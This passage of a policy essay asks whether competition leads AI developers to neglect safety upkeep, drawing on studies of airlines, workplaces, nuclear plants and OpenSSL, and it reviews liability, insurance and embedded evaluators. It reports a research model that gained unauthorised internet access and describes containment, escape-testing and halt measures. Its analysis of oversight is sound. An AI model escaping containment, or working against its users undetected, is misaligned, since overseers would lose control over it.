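Two surveys of published documents found little disclosure. The 2025 AI Agent Index, compiled by academic researchers, covered 30 AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision). The developers of 25 had published no results from their own safety tests, and the Index found no information about outside testing for 23. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index reported that developers' average transparency score had dropped from 58 to 40 out of 100 in a year. That comparison exaggerates the fall because the scoring questions changed and several secretive companies were added.

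Secrecy lowers *c* in the toy model because customers cannot punish a developer for skipping work they never knew about. It does not prove that the developer neglected that work.

### Pauses and new routines

OpenAI's record since the summer of 2026 is evidence against the idea that competition leads developers to underinvest in safety upkeep. In August, it paused some of its most important training for two weeks. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to follow, so OpenAI accepted the delay while a close rival carried on.

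OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, stopping both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company described what it had changed. Training of its most advanced models now runs without a live internet connection, and the company continually uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the containment so that engineers can close them. If someone orders a halt, a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds. OpenAI requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. It has also introduced safety cases, in which a team has to argue from evidence that a system is safe enough.

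Much of this is upkeep in the strict sense, because somebody has to keep testing the containment and reviewing each new model. It is less clear what the pauses show about upkeep before them. Both pauses followed incidents in which a model had reached somewhere it should not have been, which suggests that earlier safeguards had fallen short. A company that waits for a fault and then repairs it thoroughly differs both from one that underinvests in upkeep and from one that does the work on time.

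OpenAI does not seem to have lost customers immediately by pausing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that Anthropic, which had not paused, struggled in the third quarter relative to OpenAI, even though its revenue grew by 45% in three months. This is only weak evidence, because training affects sales months later, when the model comes out, and other things were happening at both companies. But it fits the earlier evidence that small differences in safety spending rarely determine which company grows.

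Developers have also made less publicized additions. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it monitors all standard use of coding agents by its staff. Its standard pre-launch checks now include tests of how its models handle mental health and emotional reliance over long conversations, which they did not when it released the sycophantic GPT-4o. Anthropic has been improving its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons since it activated them in May 2025. As far as outsiders can tell, the leading developers do more recurring safety work than they did two or three years ago. They also have much more to maintain and far more money, so this work's share of their overall effort could have risen or fallen.

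### Why the promises weakened

The retreat from pause pledges seems to fit a race model, but companies might also have decided that the danger was smaller than they had thought. Anthropic's statements give little support to this second explanation. Eight months after it dropped the pledge, it warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Nolan reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic's view of narrower dangers may have changed. Its new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic gave no reason, but Williams and Freund suggest that it may now think a catastrophe of that kind unlikely.

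Poor design explains more than competition does. A threshold is a bad trigger for something as drastic as a pause if no test can show that a model has reached it. Williams and Freund add that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would bring heavy burdens. And if the fifth RAND level is impossible at present, Anthropic could not have met it even without competitors.

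The fourth level is different, because Anthropic's example of an impossible standard was the fifth. Its general argument for making other safeguards conditional was that it would fall behind if it slowed down to build them while rivals did not. So bad design seems to account for some of what Anthropic gave up, and competition for some of the rest. Lack of cash is an unlikely reason for holding back now, though time and computing power are scarcer. According to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion of it.

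Politics is the hardest influence to separate out. In the same month as the policy change, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology because the company would not let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. That dispute was about what customers may do with a model, and Anthropic held its position, whereas its policy announcement complained that governments were doing too little. Political pressure can also work against speed. In June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, within days of its release, on national security grounds.

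Investors may matter more than politicians. Mills (2026) argued in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that AI companies' enormous valuations push them to keep releasing better models, and Ortutay (2026) raised the same worry about shareholders in *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*. Investors add to the competition between developers because they can move their money to whichever one is growing fastest.

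Comparing the four companies that weakened their pledges doesn't help to choose among these explanations, because all four faced the same rivals, political climate in Washington and imprecise tests. Anthropic's new policy may eventually provide better evidence, because the company has said it would adopt stronger safeguards if it had a clear lead. If it gains that lead and doesn't adopt them, it will seem more likely that the company used competition as an excuse for weakening its pledges.

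## Maintenance under competition in older industries

Airlines, factories and nuclear plants have decades of accident records, so researchers can check whether competition or financial strain led owners to neglect safety. Most companies don't track what they spend on safety, so researchers can rarely observe maintenance directly. Instead, they compare accidents and injuries at companies under more pressure with those at companies under less.

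### Airlines after a bad year

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), the economist Nancy Rose used data on 35 large US passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of sales) in the previous year. Using the previous year's margin matters because an accident itself reduces profit. She also allowed for differences in flight length, experience and foreign routes, and for the general decline in accidents.

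A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the rates of the early 1980s, that is a drop from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. The estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The association is therefore unlikely to be due entirely to some airlines having good managers who produce both profits and safety.

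The link between low profits and accidents seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear link at the largest. She suggested that big airlines might find it easier to raise money, or that the federal regulator might watch them more closely. The main doubt is whether poor maintenance was the cause. Rose had no data on maintenance, and the less profitable airlines may instead have skimped on training or kept older aircraft. Accidents are also rare, at about 1.3 per airline per year, which makes small effects hard to detect.

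Competition increased suddenly when the US government deregulated the airlines in 1978, but Rose's accident data show no rise in risk afterwards. Competition can lower profits by pushing down fares, but an airline with many rivals and a healthy margin is under less financial strain than one that is losing money.

Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University later examined 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit target, the likelihood of an accident was 7% lower, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. This complicates Rose's account, which implies that the airlines doing worst should have been the most dangerous. Perhaps managers just short of a target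 can reach it with small cuts, while those far short have no reason to try.

### Workplaces short of cash

Rose's question applies to any company that must pay for safety from limited funds. In *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) matched US government injury records for 25,380 workplaces with the accounts of the 2,251 companies that owned them, for 2002 to 2009. Their main analysis covers the workplaces that appear more than once, so it compares each workplace with itself over time.

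When a company's debt-to-assets ratio rose by 22 percentage points (one standard deviation), its workplace injuries were 5.6% higher the next year, relative to the average rate. Injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day were 6.5% higher. Past debt predicted injuries but future debt did not, so the injuries were probably not causing the debt. The effect is larger than existing estimates of how much injuries change when inspectors impose a penalty or a plant gains a union.

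A company might still take on debt for some reason that also makes its workplaces more dangerous, such as rapid growth. Cohn and Wardlaw therefore looked at three events that changed companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety:

- In 2004, a tax holiday let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008, credit dried up, which hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then.
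- Oil prices rose and fell sharply, which changed how much money oil producers had for their other businesses.

Injuries generally fell when cash flow rose, and vice versa. A one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow was associated with 8.4–11.9% fewer injuries. The oil test relies on only 150 affected workplaces at 19 companies, and Cohn and Wardlaw say they cannot fully isolate the effect of money. But a hidden cause could explain the results only if it biased three unrelated tests in the same direction.

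An earlier study found that companies with more debt committed fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that it used a small sample and counted violations instead of injuries. A company short of money may cut safety spending that inspectors do not check.

The companies probably hurt themselves by neglecting safety. An injury rate one standard deviation higher was associated with a 6.1% lower market value, though other differences between companies may explain part of that. Safety spending pays back slowly, so a company that needs cash this year may give it up even if it would eventually pay for itself. Harm to outsiders does not explain that choice, because the company itself loses money by it.

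Lenders can add to the pressure. When a company breaks the conditions of a loan, its creditors gain more say over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that the resulting push to cut costs makes work more dangerous for ordinary employees.

### Companies that just hit their forecasts

A company with plenty of cash can still be under pressure to meet stock analysts' forecasts of its earnings. If a listed company misses its forecast by a cent, its share price can fall sharply. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) compared injuries at companies that met or just beat their forecasts with injuries at companies that missed or comfortably beat them. The study used more than 35,000 yearly records from workplaces belonging to 868 companies, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the negative consequences of managing to quarterly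 earnings*.

About one worker in 24 was injured at companies that barely met their forecasts, compared with one in 27 at other companies. OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety* reports a difference of 5–15% after adjusting for other factors. Among the companies that barely met their forecasts, injuries were more common where discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight, had been cut and where output per employee was higher. Both patterns are consistent with managers cutting safety spending and pushing staff to work faster.

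The comparison could understate or overstate the effect. Some companies that missed their forecasts will have pushed staff just as hard, which would hide part of the effect. An unusually busy period might also lift a company's earnings to the forecast and raise injuries, without anyone cutting corners to reach a target.

In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), Caskey and Ozel explain that the link between earnings expectations and injuries was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries cost employers more in compensation, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Unions, compensation costs and the risk of losing contracts made injuries harder for managers to overlook.

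Financial analysts' forecasts put pressure on companies, but their attention may also discourage neglect of safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* finds fewer injuries at companies that more analysts follow, especially where internal governance is weak or few workers in the industry belong to unions. Managers at these companies were also more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls.

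### Nuclear plants that had to sell their power

Competition in nuclear power should be worrying, since the worst accidents are disastrous and an owner's liability for them is limited. From the late 1990s, many US states opened their electricity markets to competition, and regulated utilities sold about half the country's reactors to independent companies. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would ignore safety.

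Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, before and after the sales. The sold reactors had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer malfunctions that caused unplanned changes in power, and their workers received less radiation. None of these measures showed safety getting worse, but the estimates are imprecise because unsafe events are rare.

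Output rose at the same time. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, found that the reactors ran 10% more efficiently, mainly because they had fewer and shorter outages. *Electricity Market Deregulation and Environmental Regulation* (2019) confirmed the rise in output using more years of data.

In a summary for a London School of Economics blog, Hausman (2014) suggests that safety and output improved together because the plants' new owners had a stronger incentive to keep them running. Regulators had set the old utilities' prices to cover their costs, which weakened the incentive to run a plant well. The new owners earned money only when they sold power. A running reactor produces electricity much more cheaply than a fossil-fuel plant, so every day of operation was very profitable, and an unsafe plant that broke down or that the regulator shut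 earned nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 1,000-megawatt reactor sells electricity for $30 a megawatt-hour more than it costs to run. Its owner loses $720,000 for each day it is offline, so preventing a week's shutdown is worth about $5 million. In the toy model's terms, competition raised *c*, the deadliness of neglect, and the reactors changed in the same way as the worms did when heat killed the weakest.

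The improvement in safety is less certain than the absence of harm. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed emergency shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The estimated improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Their abstract does not suggest that the sales made reactors more dangerous. Hausman (2019) replied to their criticisms in *Comment*.

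Ownership also changed along with competition. A few companies bought many of the reactors, and by the time of Davis and Wolfram's study the three largest owned more than a third of the country's nuclear capacity. An owner with a dozen reactors can move experienced staff between them and learn from each one's faults.

Hausman cautions that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and that her explanation depends on a regulator with the power to close unsafe plants. An owner that expects to shut a plant soon might also skip repairs, because it has little future profit to protect. Similarly, a developer about to retire an AI model may have little commercial reason to keep patching it, even if many customers still use it.

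### The capability trap

The studies of strain and forecasts show that pressure is associated with more injuries, but they don't show how maintenance declines inside a company. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems That Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) describe one way this happens, which they call the capability trap. They based it on more than a dozen case studies in industries including chemicals, cars and telecommunications.

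A factory's output depends on how many hours people work and how much they produce per hour. The second factor, capability, grows slowly when staff maintain machines and fix the causes of faults, and it decays when they don't. If output falls short of the target, managers can ask for more hours or invest in capability. Extra hours raise output right away, while investments in capability may take months or years to do so.

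Once staff cannot work longer hours, they make more time for production by skipping maintenance. Output rises immediately, because the machines take time to break down. Repenning and Sterman call this delay the "grace period". Then breakdowns increase, repairs take up the time meant for maintenance, and output falls short again, so staff skip more maintenance. The loop can also run the other way, because preventing some breakdowns gives a team more time to prevent others.

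An invented example shows how a brief cut can become permanent. A team needs 60 hours a week for repairs and 40 for prevention. Each hour of prevention below 40 adds half an hour to weekly repairs in the next quarter, and each hour above 40 saves half an hour. In the first quarter, managers move some of the team's time to a product launch, and afterwards they restore all of it.

| Quarter | Weekly repairs: no spare time, 20 hours borrowed | Weekly repairs: 10 spare hours, 20 borrowed | Weekly repairs: 10 spare hours, 40 borrowed |
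|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 2 | 70 | 65 | 75 |
| 3 | 75 | 63 | 78 |
| 4 | 83 | 59 | 81 |

The team with no spare time never recovers, and by the sixth quarter its repairs need more hours than it has. The team with ten spare hours recovers from the smaller loan but not from the larger one. *Making the Numbers?* (Repenning and Henderson, 2010) uses such a tipping point to explain why chasing short-term earnings only occasionally ends in disaster. The practice does little lasting harm unless it pushes a firm below the threshold, where the decline reinforces itself.

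Managers may not notice that workers under pressure are skipping maintenance, because the pressure appears to work. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager demands more effort and gets the equivalent of six extra hours per worker each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks and four from skipped maintenance and training. If the manager credits all six to harder work, the policy looks three times as effective as it is. Staff have good reason to hide the shortcuts, and when output drops months later, managers are likely to blame them for slacking.

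By 1991, the chemical company Du Pont was spending 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the industry's best companies, yet its plants were running 10–15% less of the time. Most of the effort went into repairing breakdowns rather than preventing them. Total spending can therefore be a misleading measure of how well plants are maintained, as safety spending would be at an AI developer whose safety staff spent all their time responding to incidents.

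Du Pont built a simulation game in which employees could watch maintenance fail and recover within hours. At plants that adopted the programme, maintenance costs fell by an average of 20%, while at 23 comparable plants that did not, they rose by 7%. The oil company BP then used the game at its refinery in Lima, Ohio. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but pump failures dropped from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. One team there needed two weeks' work and $5,000 to stop a waste of butane worth $1.5 million a year, which its members had known how to fix for eight years.

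These results come partly from people who ran the programmes, and plants that chose to join may have been more willing to change than others. The trap can also occur without competition. *The Capability Trap* suggests that it contributed to the fatal collapse of a Minneapolis highway bridge maintained by a public agency. Competition may start the cycle by raising targets, but a tight public budget can also start it.

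### Drift towards an unseen boundary

In the capability trap, neglect eventually reduces output, which gives managers a signal. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Jens Rasmussen (1997) was concerned with neglect that may give no signal until an accident. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving in a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they can accept if it crosses the second, and the work is no longer safe if it crosses the third.

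Managers cut costs to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to do their jobs to avoid overload. Psych Safety's *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* compares the individual adjustments to Brownian motion, the random jiggling of particles in a liquid. Each adjustment is small and may be sensible on its own, but the pressures to reduce cost and effort are constant, so together the adjustments move the work towards the safety boundary.

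The boundary is also hard to see. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021) explains that people act on where they believe it is. Well-protected systems have several layers of defence, so breaking one rule usually has no visible effect, and each shortcut that causes no harm makes the next seem safer. If an AI developer has an input filter, an output filter and staff who review suspicious accounts, the reviewers could fall months behind before anyone noticed.

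An explosion at another BP refinery, in Texas City, killed 15 workers in 2005. Cohn and Wardlaw report that US investigators attributed the explosion partly to a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

Rasmussen drew on investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. Investigators can nearly always find shortcuts that preceded an accident, but nobody investigates the organisations that took similar shortcuts and had no accident. Rasmussen's model describes the direction of movement but not its speed, so it cannot predict how long a company has before an accident. It also allows for opposing forces, such as a regulator or a strong safety team. Without them, the nuclear plants would have been likely to drift.

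### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

The older case closest to AI is probably OpenSSL, a free software library that encrypts traffic between websites and their visitors. Like an AI model, it needs continual patching as attackers learn new methods, and its users cannot easily tell whether anyone is doing this work.

In April 2014, researchers disclosed a flaw in OpenSSL called Heartbleed. A computer can check that its connection to another is alive by sending a short message, stating its length and asking for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive other contents of the server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The developer who reviewed the contributor's faulty code had missed the mistake, which was in released versions for two years and exposed about half a million secure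 websites.

Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, but the project had only one full-time developer. Steve Marquess, who handled its finances, wrote that it received about $2,000 a year in donations. The rest of its income came from consulting and support contracts, which paid mostly for work that particular customers wanted rather than for general upkeep.

OpenSSL was neglected because its users could all benefit from maintenance whether or not they paid for it, not because software projects were competing with each other. Suppose 100 companies would each save $50,000 a year if somebody spent $1 million on upkeep. Together they would save $5 million a year, but no company would pay $1 million to save $50,000. Competition among these companies makes the problem slightly worse, because a company that paid would also be helping its competitors.

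After Heartbleed, a dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to support shared software, and their money paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers. The computer scientist James Walden studied the project's records in 2020 and found that monthly code changes had tripled by the end of 2016. The code had become simpler, and developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities.

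Extra money does not prevent every mistake. Apple, which was not short of funds, had to fix a serious error in its own encryption code two months before Heartbleed. OpenSSL is also a single project without a comparison group. But its routine work grew after the funding arrived, which makes it likely that lack of money had been holding the work back. Walden warned against judging a project by its number of known vulnerabilities, because a low number may mean that nobody is looking for them. The same caution applies to an AI developer that reports few incidents.

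### Which industries neglect upkeep

The number of competitors is a poor guide to whether maintenance will be neglected. US airlines and nuclear plants did not become measurably more dangerous when they began to compete freely, while OpenSSL deteriorated under hardly any competitive pressure. The cases differ more in who loses money when maintenance fails and in whether anyone with power over the operator can see the neglect.

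| Case | Cost to the operator when upkeep fails | Who can see neglect and act on it | Sign of neglect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants sold to competitive owners | Immediate loss of sales | A regulator that can close the plant | None found |
| Airlines | Heavy, but only after a rare accident | A regulator, perhaps less closely at small airlines | More accidents after poor years, mainly at small airlines |
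| Ordinary workplaces | Delayed, with workers bearing much of the harm | Unions, insurers and government customers, in some places | More injuries when money is short or a target is close |
| OpenSSL before 2014 | Almost none | Anyone able to read the code, though few did | One full-time developer for software used worldwide |

The table omits customers because they rarely make companies keep up maintenance. Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that safety is arguably the most important quality an airline offers, yet airlines seldom compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures.

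Operators are most likely to neglect maintenance when they are short of money or chasing a target, have no spare staff time, and can delay it without losing sales. The leading AI developers have plenty of cash, so the evidence on debt applies to them less than the evidence on targets. Developers that sell shares to the public will have quarterly forecasts to meet.

Much also depends on whether the same work keeps a product both safe and running, as it does at a reactor. The work that keeps an AI product running often doesn't keep it safe. A chatbot's owner will probably maintain the servers well, because an outage loses sales within minutes. But if the chatbot slowly worsens some users' delusions, it stays online and may even gain usage, so the owner can cut the staff who look for such cases without any immediate loss. Models that anyone can download are closer to OpenSSL, because thousands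 of companies may rely on the same one while none has enough reason to pay for its upkeep.

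## What moves resources toward maintenance

In the toy model of an expanding population, the best share of a budget to spend on upkeep is √(*c*/*b*), where *c* is the deadliness of neglect and *b* is how fast a developer could grow if it spent nothing on upkeep. With *c* at 0.02 and *b* at 1, the best share is 14%. This share doubles if neglect becomes four times as deadly, or if spending on growth becomes a quarter as productive. If upkeep earns back a fraction *a* of the growth it displaces, the best share is √(*c*/((1 − *a*)*b*)), which is double the original share when *a* is three-quarters.

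| What changes | From | To | Best share | Policies that might do it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadliness of neglect, *c* | 0.02 | 0.08 | 14% to 28% | Inspection, liability, insurance, disclosure |
| Productivity of growth spending, *b* | 1 | 0.25 | 14% to 28% | Agreements to slow down |
| Fraction of upkeep's cost that comes back as growth, *a* | 0 | 0.75 | 14% to 28% | Safety work that improves the product |

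In a saturated market with a displacement risk of 0.1, the same increase in *c* raises the best share from 29% to only 40%.

To increase upkeep, a penalty has to depend on how much upkeep a developer does. A penalty that hit careful and careless developers alike would raise the background hazard, which has no effect on upkeep in a freely expanding population and lowers it in a saturated market.

### Inspection and licensing

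An inspector who can close a badly maintained operation raises *c* directly, much as heat did for Chen and Maklakov's worms. The best evidence that inspection works comes from ordinary workplaces. In a 2012 study, David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 California workplaces randomly selected for safety inspections with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not selected. Inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injuries by 26%, and they found no sign of job losses.

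Injuries at a sawmill are easier to count than failures of an AI safeguard, so an AI inspector would have to judge the maintenance itself. Few people can do that, and many of them already work for the developers.

In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*).

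Regulators may do more to encourage maintenance by requiring ongoing proof of it than by having the power to block a release. A developer that needs permission only once has a strong reason to test thoroughly before launch, but this gives it no new reason to patch its filters six months later. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by making an aircraft's certificate depend on continued maintenance. A licence for an AI model could similarly expire unless the developer showed that its monitoring still worked.

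### Making developers pay for harm

Much of the damage from neglected upkeep falls on outsiders. The 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) thought that AI users and the public were most exposed to AI risks, but that developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. Liability would move some of the cost back to developers. If outsiders lose eight times as much as the developer, making the developer pay three-eighths of their losses would quadruple *c*.

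In October 2026 this idea had support within the Trump administration. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argued that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). But there are few precedents on how careful a developer has to be, or on how to divide blame between the developer and a customer who gave the model its instructions.

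Several proposals would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it took every precaution. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) compares this to the rule for someone who keeps a tiger. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thought courts were generally unlikely to apply strict liability to AI makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). Applying it to them would therefore probably require new legislation.

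In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues for strict liability on the grounds that nobody can entirely remove the danger that advanced AI poses to digital infrastructure. The Future of Life Institute (2026) makes a more practical argument for its model bill on catastrophic harm, which is that victims would struggle to prove negligence because developers hold the records of how they trained and tested their models.

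Kahn warns that strict liability might discourage developers from releasing models openly. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that it could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raised their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety was worth.

Members of Congress have proposed narrower changes. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). After winning both chambers in November, Democrats began preparing bills on liability and on independent testing of advanced systems (EconoTimes,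 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

States are suing over AI harms without waiting for Congress. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, borrowing their approach from New Mexico's consumer-protection case against Meta. A state can sue over harms too small or too scattered for individual victims to take to court. If the states win, OpenAI alone will pay, so the suits could raise *c* for the kinds of neglect they cover. They will do less to encourage maintenance that prevents other harms, such as attacks on computer networks.

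### When a company cannot pay

In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described a limit to these incentives, which he called the judgment-proof problem. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to care about damage beyond that point.

Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 trillion of damage, and $600 million of extra upkeep would halve that chance. The upkeep would prevent $10 billion of expected damage. But under strict liability the developer can pay no more than the $100 billion it has, so its expected liability is only $1 billion a year. Halving the risk would save it $500 million, so it will not spend $600 million on the upkeep.

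Strict liability works badly when a company cannot cover the damage it causes. The older rule of negligence, under which a company pays only if it was careless, can work better in that case. If a court would count the extra upkeep as reasonable care, the developer can spend $600 million on it and avoid the whole expected payment of $1 billion. But negligence works badly when nobody can show what the company did. Better records of upkeep would help with that problem, though not with a company's inability to cover the damage.

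Criminal penalties for executives, as in the Hawley–Murphy bill, are one way around the limit, because a prison sentence does not depend on the company's assets. Under another proposal, published in Lawfare, leading AI companies would jointly pay for any catastrophic damage that the responsible company could not afford. The proposal is modeled on state funds that pay the customers of failed insurers.

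Joint payment would give developers a reason to watch each other, but it would not put careless developers at a disadvantage if everyone paid the same. With nine equal developers, each would pay for only a ninth of the excess damage its own neglect caused. Charging the worst-maintained developers more would restore the incentive to maintain systems, but someone would have to identify them.

### What insurance adds

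Insurance can make a developer pay for neglect sooner. A disaster might happen in ten years or never, but an insurer that sees poor monitoring can raise the premium at the next renewal. Managers who would ignore a small chance of ruin may still respond to a higher premium.

Insurance encourages maintenance only if the insurer can tell good upkeep from bad. Suppose liability has raised *c* from 0.02 to 0.08, and an insurer then covers all the added losses for a premium that is the same for every developer. A careless developer no longer bears any added loss from neglect, so the best share for it to spend on maintenance falls from 28% back to 14%.

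Insurers may not want the business anyway, as the title *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) suggests. Insurers usually set premiums using thousands of past claims, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers and no record of catastrophic claims. The Institute for Law & AI adds that developers have no reason to buy cover against harm to others unless they expect to be liable for it. Insurance therefore cannot replace liability.

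*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the AI companies it covers. The companies would pay for each other's accidents, so they would have reason to enforce standards, review each other's incidents and pool safety research. The proposal is partly a response to the weakness of lawsuits, most of which end in a settlement drafted by lawyers, without an expert establishing what went wrong. Rivals make well-informed inspectors, but they may also agree to be lenient with each other, especially if strict standards would slow them all down.

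### Assessors inside the companies

If only a quarter of failures are exposed, a developer will act as if *c* were a quarter of its full value. Exposing the rest would double the best share in the expanding case, even if the penalties stayed the same.

Until recently, outside testers mostly saw a finished model shortly before its release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught that summer's break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the model and also on the company's procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. These procedures are part of maintenance, and an assessor has to be inside the company to see them.

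In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. METR has six people at Anthropic. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to remove some sensitive information (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

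Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A month after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of groups but argued that the terms fell well short of employee-level access. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own accounts of the terms, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively.

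| Assessor and company | Access | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions, and must normally confirm what its employees tell the assessors |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks on site, with OpenAI deciding on any further access | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on models used only inside the company |

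All three groups can tell the public when the restrictions have affected their conclusions. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, and it will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

This access has so far been useful but limited. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo Research complained in December that OpenAI had narrowed its access, which might leave Apollo unable to determine with confidence whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model working against its users.

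METR's first assessment at Anthropic examined how much AI was speeding up research, and most of OpenAI's assessments concern how its models behave. METR also plans to test how well OpenAI's monitoring holds up under stress, which is the closest of these assessments to a check on maintenance. An assessor with good access could also report what share of computing power and staff time goes to maintenance. Yearly visits could show whether that share is falling, which a single six-week visit cannot do.

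### Disclosure and incident reports

California and the European Union have made some disclosure compulsory. California's law, signed in September 2025, requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that the law caps financial penalties at $1 million. Anthropic was spending more than that per hour in 2025.

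The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025 and continue after a model's release. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission gained the power to fine companies in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum fine is $300 million, which is 300 times California's limit.

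California's law may not last in its present form, because the Senate's September draft would override state AI laws. The Trump administration's new AI task force told companies on 9 October to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and threatened unspecified consequences for delay. It has since begun setting up a reporting system.

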